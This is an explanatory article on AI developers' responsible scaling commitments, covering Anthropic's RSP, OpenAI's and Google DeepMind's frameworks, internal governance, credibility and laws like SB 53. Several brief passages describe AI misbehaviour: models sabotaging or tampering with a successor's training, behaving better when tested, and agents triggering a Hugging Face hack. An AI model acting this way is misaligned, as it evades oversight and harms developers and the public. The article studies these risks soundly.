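# Responsible scaling commitments: how AI companies' safety pledges connect to company policy and government regulation

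## What is a responsible scaling commitment?

A responsible scaling commitment is an AI developer's promise to put stronger safeguards around its future models as they become more capable. In the strictest form, the developer also promises not to train or release a model until the safeguards exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such commitments in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed, and at least nine other companies have since published similar documents. These documents are generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. No law required the early frameworks, but California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them.

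### Why the promise is conditional

"Scaling" means making AI systems more capable. The first version of Anthropic's RSP (2023) listed two ways to do this, using more computing power in training and improving algorithms. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an essay published the same month by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, included other ways. For example, a developer can give an existing model new tools or find better ways to prompt it. A model can therefore become more dangerous after training ends.

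AI developers can predict overall progress much better than the arrival of specific skills. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), Anthropic's chief executive told governments at the UK summit in November 2023 that computing power for AI was growing eightfold a year and that overall improvement was predictable. But he said it was very hard to predict when a model would acquire a particular skill, such as the ability to construct a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, like a rocket boost.

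An AI company does not know which dangers to prepare for, or when. An if-then commitment lets it decide in advance that if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place. METR thought that people who fear catastrophe and people who think it is too early to worry could accept the same rule, because they disagree only about whether the condition will be met. METR added that the tests must be accurate enough to show whether a model has met the condition, and this proviso has turned out to matter a great deal.

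### One commitment from start to finish

METR gave the example of help with biological weapons, which most frameworks cover. It wrote that someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon. A language model that walked would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols in detail would make that expertise far easier to get.

The developer first chooses a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic's 2023 threshold was a model that would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, one causing damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The company measured the increase in risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded rival companies' models from that baseline because it reasoned that another firm's dangerous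 model would not make Anthropic's acceptable.

The dangerous-capability evaluation comes next and tests whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close. Anthropic planned to start with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and to run thorough ones only on models that did well. Testers have to get the model's best performance, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may seem to lack knowledge it has, and someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing. Anthropic therefore counted any ability that someone could bring out with extra work costing less than 1% of the original training.

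Training can also overshoot a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic planned frequent tests with a safety margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that a model of that ability would have needed without improvements in technique. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from new tools and fine-tuning. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, when a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level that worried the company. If a model fell just below the trigger at one test, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of one and a half for training that continued during testing. The margin is reliable only if dangerous ability rises fairly steadily with effective compute, but Amodei warned that particular skills arrive unpredictably.

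If the model crosses the threshold, the company must secure its weights before any further training and protect against misuse before deployment. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's controls, so a dangerous model is a hazard even if the company never releases it. Anthropic promised that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. It also counted use by its own staff as deployment. The main tool against misuse is the classifier, a filter that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. World-class specialists then test the protected model, and they must be unable to extract anything that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic estimated that this testing would take at least many dozens of hours per subject.

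The 2023 policy went beyond ordinary safety planning because it did not let Anthropic continue training without the required safeguards. If a model triggered the test before the security measures were ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test was too sensitive. If it was, the company would write a better test, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was near the threshold, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If it had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, and company leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic first activated safeguards at this level in May 2025.

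### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of work by METR, then called ARC Evals, and the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic credited both when it published its policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR published its own essay.

METR asked for five components in a good policy:

- **Limits:** the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe.
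- **Protections:** the current safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- **Response:** whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot improve quickly.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its word, and what stops it from changing the policy hastily or out of sight.

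METR also recognized that the scheme could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while careless ones raced ahead. It suggested that a developer might in some circumstances continue scaling if it judged the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities plainly that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Concern about careless competitors was there from the beginning, and it was central when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

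Anthropic arranged its promises in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic put its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous ability but whose help was unreliable or no better than a search engine's. ASL-3 was the level in the biological example. A model could also reach it by showing early signs of autonomy, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to self-replication.

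The original commitment did not define ASL-4. Anthropic promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model, and guessed that it would cover models that could replicate themselves in the real world, greatly accelerate AI research, or become the main source of national security risk in some major area. Much of the commitment was a promise to make further commitments later. The biosafety comparison fails here, as Anthropic acknowledged, because the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs dealt with systems that nobody had built.

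OpenAI published its framework in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). Both used thresholds, as Anthropic had, but worded them differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the texts as of December 2025. OpenAI's lower biological threshold depended on whether a model gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depended on how much more harm people with low to medium resources could do than in a world without generative AI. Anthropic's depended on whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The same model might therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attributes the mismatch to companies setting their thresholds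 ad hoc, with little justification.

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025: the first three, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still used that count in July 2026, so "at least twelve" is the safest figure for late 2026. Not all twelve frameworks contain scaling commitments in the full sense. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight.

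Some well-known developers are missing from the list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded review of nine companies, found no published framework at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and urged France's Mistral to publish a full one. The idea has nevertheless spread beyond the companies with published frameworks. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei, recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The recommendation does not commit any of those companies to such testing.

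### What Anthropic hoped the policy would do

Anthropic wanted the policy to change more than its own conduct. When it released the policy's third version, it described four effects it had hoped for in 2023 (Anthropic, 2026).

Making a safeguard a condition of launching the next model gives everyone at the company who wants the launch a reason to get the safeguard built. Amodei told the summit that missing a deadline under the policy should directly affect the company's ability to train models and ship products on time, and that the security and testing teams had already had to increase hiring.

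Another was imitation by rivals, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2023) hoped that a shared standard would lead companies to compete to solve safety problems, since they would have to solve them before scaling further. Such policies might then become industry norms or inform legislation. Amodei described them as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

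Anthropic also hoped for agreement about risk. When tests showed that a model had reached a threshold, the company would put its own safeguards in place and present the results to other developers and governments as evidence that they should act too.

Finally, Anthropic hoped that governments would help with the highest levels. Some safeguards it envisaged for those levels, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It expected the world to see the danger clearly by the time models became that capable.

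These hopes depended on one another. Clear test results were supposed to help bring governments in, and government help was supposed to make the hardest safeguards achievable. Anthropic says part of the plan went reasonably well: the policy pushed its staff to develop better classifiers, and other companies adopted similar frameworks. But it says models approached thresholds without clearly passing them, which left the company with a weak case to make to others, and governments acted slowly. Anthropic wrote this assessment to explain why it was changing its policy. Outsiders can check against METR's list whether other companies adopted similar frameworks, but they largely have to take Anthropic's word for the policy's effect on its staff.

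### Pledges, frameworks and binding rules

People use the word "commitment" for arrangements of very different force. Three questions separate them.

| | Who writes it? | Who can change it? | Who can punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Companies together, a government or an outside body | The parties to it, though any company can walk away | Nobody, under the pledge itself |
| Safety framework | The company | The company | Nobody outside the company, under the framework itself |
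| Binding rule | A legislature or regulator | The legislature or regulator | A court or regulator |

A pledge is a voluntary promise that companies make jointly or to a government. The newest example is the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed in December 2026. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III brought the parties together. No signatory can rewrite a pledge alone, but each company can usually decide what keeping it involves.

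A safety framework is more specific and much easier to change. At Anthropic, the board must approve amendments to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outside experts with no financial stake in the company. Even so, METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

A binding rule applies even to companies that never agreed to it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in 2025, is the clearest American case. It requires a large developer to write its own safety framework, publish it and comply with it, so a company can now break the law by breaching thresholds it chose for itself. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, the legal news service Mondaq reports, and only the Attorney General can recover the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.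 New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies verify what they claim about it.

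## How does a commitment become a rule inside a company?

Even when a law holds a developer to its own safety framework, someone inside the company has to decide what the framework requires of a particular model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make most of those decisions, and the RSO is responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets out how a decision reaches them and who can question it.

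### From a draft to a decision

The procedure centres on the Risk Report, a public assessment that Anthropic issues every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model, as well as any model used only by staff that poses much greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

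Suppose Anthropic has a new model that is far better at biology than the last one. Specialists on its staff test the model, estimate how much harm it could still do with the safeguards on, and draft a report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and Anthropic will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters can use the comments to improve the report, but the internal comments also go with it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), so the drafters can't hide a colleague's objection by ignoring it.

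Some of this criticism is documented. When Anthropic reported in February 2026 on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, it gave an internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it had cut from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft internal review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report among the documents METR saw. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes, even though Claude is the subject of that assessment.

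The chief executive and the RSO then make the "ultimate determination", as the policy calls it, of whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ordinarily, neither body has to agree, and the policy does not require the company to wait for their response before releasing the model.

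Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so it may release a model between two of them. If it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. If only staff use the model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. In the next Risk Report, it must review any such internal deployment that would otherwise have gone unreviewed and discuss whether the decision to deploy still looks reasonable. Staff could be working with a riskier model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about it. During that time, the main safeguard is the RSO's approval.

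### When the board and the Trust must approve

The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If the company relies even partly on this argument while the industry's overall risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

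It makes sense to require extra approval for this argument, because any company in a race can make it. But the requirement depends on the type of argument, not the level of danger. Executives who wrongly conclude that a model's absolute risk is low can approve the report alone, but they need two more signatures if they admit that the risk is high and point to competitors. This gives them some reason to report that the risk is low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI, identifies a similar flaw in the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have led to costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

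Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. This requirement would apply regardless of how the executives argued their case. Version 3.4 does not include it or specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major role". The RSO decides how to interpret the policy, so that question would presumably go first to the RSO, one of the two people whose authority it limits.

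In April 2026, after the February rewrite, Anthropic gave the Trust regular briefings and the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The Trust can also declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic must then commission an outside review, but only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, the point at which AI could replace the company's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress.

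The Trust's greatest power comes from Anthropic's corporate structure, not the RSP. The company described that structure in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can elect and remove a majority of the board. It does so through a single share that carries no right to profits. A separate share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

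The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a seat it does not fully control. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The Trust elects three directors on its own, and the other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders are likely to control the committee. If the founders and the trustees disagreed about whether a model was safe, the trustees could replace three directors by themselves, but not the seventh, who would have the deciding vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told HeadTopics' original source that the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point.

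### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments for the board to approve. The board must consult the Trust, but the Trust has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it does not have to give advance notice.

Anthropic's public changelog makes it hard to change the policy without public notice, but it does little to prevent hasty changes. All five 2026 versions took effect between February 24 and July 8.

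The April amendment strengthened the Trust, while the July amendment narrowed the group of employees who must receive the full, unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic also reworded the automated-research threshold in both months. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace of progress level. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then be likely to continue rather than accelerate. This reasoning is open to inspection, which counts in its favour, but the same two people propose the threshold's wording and approve the finding on whether a model has reached it.

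Critics and defenders of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy agree that the company was always allowed to amend it, but they disagree about what Anthropic had led people to expect. Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions specifically warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to come away with the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new text is designed above all for flexibility. A rule that its author can amend still has some force, because the author has to change it in public and take the criticism, but that force depends on people noticing and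 caring.

Flexibility also lets a company be more cautious than its policy requires. Anthropic clarified in April that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, whether or not the RSP requires it. In November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

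### What an employee can do

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name. The employee can choose who receives the report, and the options include the RSO and at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct what it finds and keep a record. The board receives a quarterly update that includes the reports investigators could not substantiate. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

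AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the policy governing the reporting channel covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published at the time of AIWI's analysis. The February rewrite also reduced what counts as a breach. For example, Anthropic now keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but states that they are not hard commitments. Missing a security goal is therefore not a breach, but the next Risk Report must disclose the failure, so an employee could report Anthropic for hiding it. The chief executive and the RSO also comply with the policy if they follow every step, even if an employee considers their conclusion reckless. The employee's best chance to object is earlier, during the internal review of the draft.

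Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, but the protection is weak in that Anthropic itself judges whether it has kept the promise. In March 2026 it published an updated version of the detailed rules, which added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful because many people would want to check their reading of a long policy before accusing a colleague.

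The RSP also covers non-disparagement agreements, in which an employee agrees not to criticise the company. Anthropic promises not to use them in a way that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from publicly raising safety concerns. Any agreement that does include a non-disparagement clause must leave the person free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The RSP makes no matching promise about confidentiality, so a former employee who raises a concern about a model may be unable to reveal the test result behind it.

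Employees can object only to what they know about, so Anthropic must share each final Risk Report, without redactions, with at least 200 of its staff. All staff with regular security clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Before July, they were all entitled to the full text. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company. This concern is reasonable, since stolen model weights and leaked methods are among the dangers the policy addresses. Two hundred readers are enough to make it hard for executives to publish a misleading summary unnoticed. But the policy does not specify how the company picks them, and a group made up mostly of people who worked on the report would be a much weaker check than one drawn from across the company.

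### Checking that the company followed its own procedure

Anthropic regularly reviews its compliance with the policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside review. The outside review covers the main procedural commitments, not substantive outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that specialists wrote a Risk Report, that colleagues commented on it, and that the right people signed it, without asking whether its conclusion was correct. Outside evaluators have begun to examine the substance under separate arrangements. These evaluators include embedded ones, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes as a voluntary step.

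In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the 2023 policy called for. They had also replaced some of the tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading an amendment was required. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

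In response to these lapses, Anthropic began to track the missing techniques systematically. But it also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and replaced the sixfold margin with a looser requirement to estimate how further progress would affect results. It argued that the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing well, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Even so, when its practice diverged from its policy, Anthropic often changed the policy. Outsiders could see this only because the company chose to publish the review.

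Some of that disclosure is now compulsory, because each Risk Report must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one. The August 2026 report described a large departure. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, a period covering 133 million exchanges. The reporting rule made the failure public, but it did so late and could not itself restore the filters.

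### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also leaves the final decision with management. Management appoints senior staff to a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee can accept or reject the advice and decides whether to deploy. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand information, and the board can reverse them.

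Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, which the company has since revised, relied on committees. When a model came close to a capability threshold, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council had to review and approve the plan for dealing with it. The framework named councils only as examples, so a reader could not tell which one would have the final say on a given model.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
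|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive or a designated person, on the advice of a staff group | Internal councils |
| Who can block or reverse the decision? | The board or the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | The board | The framework names nobody above the councils |
| Who hears complaints from staff? | The RSO, another executive or, if the complaint is about the RSO, a board member | The company, under its policy on raising concerns | The framework describes no channel |

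OpenAI's text was the clearest about the board's power to reverse decisions. Anthropic's board presumably has a similar power, since a board can normally instruct or replace a chief executive, but the RSP does not make this explicit. Of the three companies, only Anthropic gives a formal role to a body outside the board whose members have no financial stake. None of the three texts routinely required the board to approve a dangerous model before its release.

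### The case for internal audit

Banks and other large companies usually have an internal audit function, a team that tests whether the company's risk controls work and reports directly to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI companies should have one too. In the standard model of risk management, operational staff handle risks as they arise, and risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and of senior management.

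Schuett finds that leading AI developers do not seem to follow established good practice in governing risk. Their boards depend on management for information about management's own performance. Auditors could find practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that auditors slow a company down, that executives can capture them, and that their value depends on their ability to recognise bad practices. This last limitation is serious because experts still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities.

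At Anthropic, the RSO oversees the policy's implementation, approves decisions under it, interprets it, proposes amendments and receives complaints about breaches. Under Schuett's model, people who do not answer to management would at least receive the complaints and check the RSO's other work. The RSP provides for regular internal reviews but does not specify who conducts them or whether the reviewers report to the board. The yearly outside review is more independent, but an outsider who visits once a year and looks only at procedure will miss things that a permanent team with access to the company's systems could find. Such a team might have noticed sooner that a filter was off.

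### Resignation as a check

Employees who no longer trust these procedures can leave and explain why. In 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and David Robinson from OpenAI, and both publicly criticised how AI companies handle safety. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

A resignation can attract attention that a quarterly update to the board never will, and a company that competes for scarce researchers has reason to fear it. The clause on non-disparagement agreements matters most here, because outsiders learn little from a departure if the person cannot talk about it. Even when the person speaks frankly, outsiders often cannot tell whether the company broke its policy or followed a policy that the employee thought too weak. Only breaking the policy would count as noncompliance under the RSP. The company also loses someone who might have objected to the next draft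 of the policy.

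## What makes a commitment credible, and who can check it?

It is hard for outsiders to rely on a company's safety framework because the company that made the promises also interprets them and can rewrite them. In an ordinary contract, the other party can object to a self-serving interpretation and sue over a breach, but a safety framework has no other party unless a law provides one.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best plan for a government to announce may stop being the best plan once people have reacted to it. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain should announce that it will never build flood defences there. But if people build houses anyway, the sensible thing is to protect them, and people who foresee this will build. An AI company's promise to pause has the same weakness.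 In 2023 the promise required little of a company, because no model was close to the thresholds, and it could win the company goodwill straight away. The company has to make a sacrifice only when a model reaches a threshold, and by then it already has the goodwill.

The classic way to make a promise believable, described in Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is to give up the freedom to break it or arrange to lose something by breaking it.

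### Five tests

This reasoning suggests five tests for an AI company's commitment. Is it specific enough that the company could break it? Could outsiders see a breach? Would breaking it harm the company? Is it hard to amend? Can the company keep it?

A company cannot break a promise to take "appropriate" measures if it decides what is appropriate. Anthropic's late round of tests counted as a lapse only because its policy set a deadline. But a company that writes exact rules for a technology it does not yet understand will soon have good reasons to change them.

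Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but they cannot check most of the promises that matter for safety, because those concern security, training and internal use. For example, they had no way of seeing that Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off on contractor platforms.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a government can convince rivals that it means its threats. A leader can "tie hands" by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or "sink costs" by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops. A safety framework mostly ties hands, because the company faces consequences only if it breaks its word and somebody notices.

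A promise that the company can easily amend is weak even if it passes the other tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy no longer contained its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by then. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic's main version history did not flag the change, but the company had disclosed it in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page, where few people would look. Anthropic also replied that its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had covered detailed warning-sign tests as well.

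Finally, a company may sincerely promise something it cannot do alone, such as protecting its models against misuse by states. If it fails, outsiders learn little about its honesty.

A company can also pass all five tests by promising less. Anthropic's 2023 rule on pausing was demanding, but outsiders could hardly observe training, and the board could amend the rule. Anthropic's current duty to publish Risk Reports is more credible because it is specific, visible and well within the company's power, but it prevents less than the pausing rule did.

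### When breaking the promise is cheaper

The pressure on a promise can be put as a simple inequality. A purely self-interested company keeps its promise when

p(S + R) ≥ C

where p is the chance that someone detects a breach, S is the legal sanction, R is the loss of reputation and C is the cost of keeping the promise.

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a launch until the safeguards are ready would cost a company $500 million. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone would detect a breach. If someone did, it would pay a $1 million penalty, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and lose $300 million from damage to its reputation. The expected cost of breaking the promise is half of $301 million, or about $150 million, so the company would be roughly $350 million better off breaking it.

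At those odds of detection, S + R would have to reach $1 billion to give the company a financial reason to keep its promise. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if detection were certain, the company would lose $301 million by breaking the promise and $500 million by keeping it. A larger fine could be enough, but it would have to be $700 million if the other figures stayed the same.

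Vague wording weakens the promise by lowering p. If outsiders have an 80% chance of learning what the company did, but only a 50% chance of agreeing that it broke a rule, p falls to 40%. An easy amendment procedure gives the company another option, which the inequality leaves out. Even if S + R reached $1 billion, the company would rewrite the policy first if doing so lost it only $100 million in goodwill.

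R is the hardest of these figures to estimate, and it makes up almost all of the penalty in the example. It also depends on competitors, because angry customers are unlikely to leave unless they have a better alternative. The inequality also leaves out any motive other than money. Leaders who believe in the safeguards will willingly bear some of the cost, so a promise may hold even when breaking it would be more profitable.

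### Sacrifices as evidence

Outsiders cannot see how much a company's leaders care about safety, but they can look at what those leaders have given up. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains that a sacrifice is informative only if it is harder for people who lack the quality in question than for people who have it, since otherwise everyone would make it.

Amodei has defended Anthropic with this kind of evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had questioned what sort of company Anthropic is. Amodei listed decisions that included supporting SB 53, filtering biology requests very aggressively, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's own list included $500 billion of computing deals, the February 2026 rewrite of the RSP, and a draft bill from Anthropic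 that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. thezvi accepts that the decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. By Spence's reasoning, that would weaken them as a signal, because a company that cared less about safety might have done the same. The decisions are still some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept losses, but they do not show how large a loss the leaders would accept or oblige them to accept another.

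### What twelve frameworks actually promise

The most detailed study of the frameworks' wording comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check how each one was reached.

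Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
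| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and monitoring whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Deciding who makes decisions, who checks them and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

The overall ceiling was 54%, three times the median. This undercuts the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each of them. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy arrangements other industries have used for decades, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

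The low scores do not by themselves show that the companies are reckless, since AI risk management is young, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and nuclear power is a demanding comparison. Their findings on wording are more damaging. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Companies often promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. It was often unclear who had the final decision. The researchers conclude that such vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. They think the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to helping outsiders hold them to account.

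They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

A study of documents cannot show how a company behaves. A company might test carefully despite having a thin framework, or ignore a detailed one. The researchers also recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could raise its score by adding text. The scores go out of date quickly too. Anthropic earned its top score before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers safety practices beyond the frameworks, but outside graders still have limited means of checking what happens inside a company.

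### Why evaluators want to work inside

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, cyberattacks and laboratory planning, among other things. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but they show much less about whether the company is keeping its promises.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outside testers should work inside AI companies. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every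 place where the model runs. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, could in principle catch such things. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Anthropic expects these evaluators to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. That would raise p, the chance of detection. It might also raise R, because customers and journalists would take a breach more seriously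 if a respected evaluator confirmed it.

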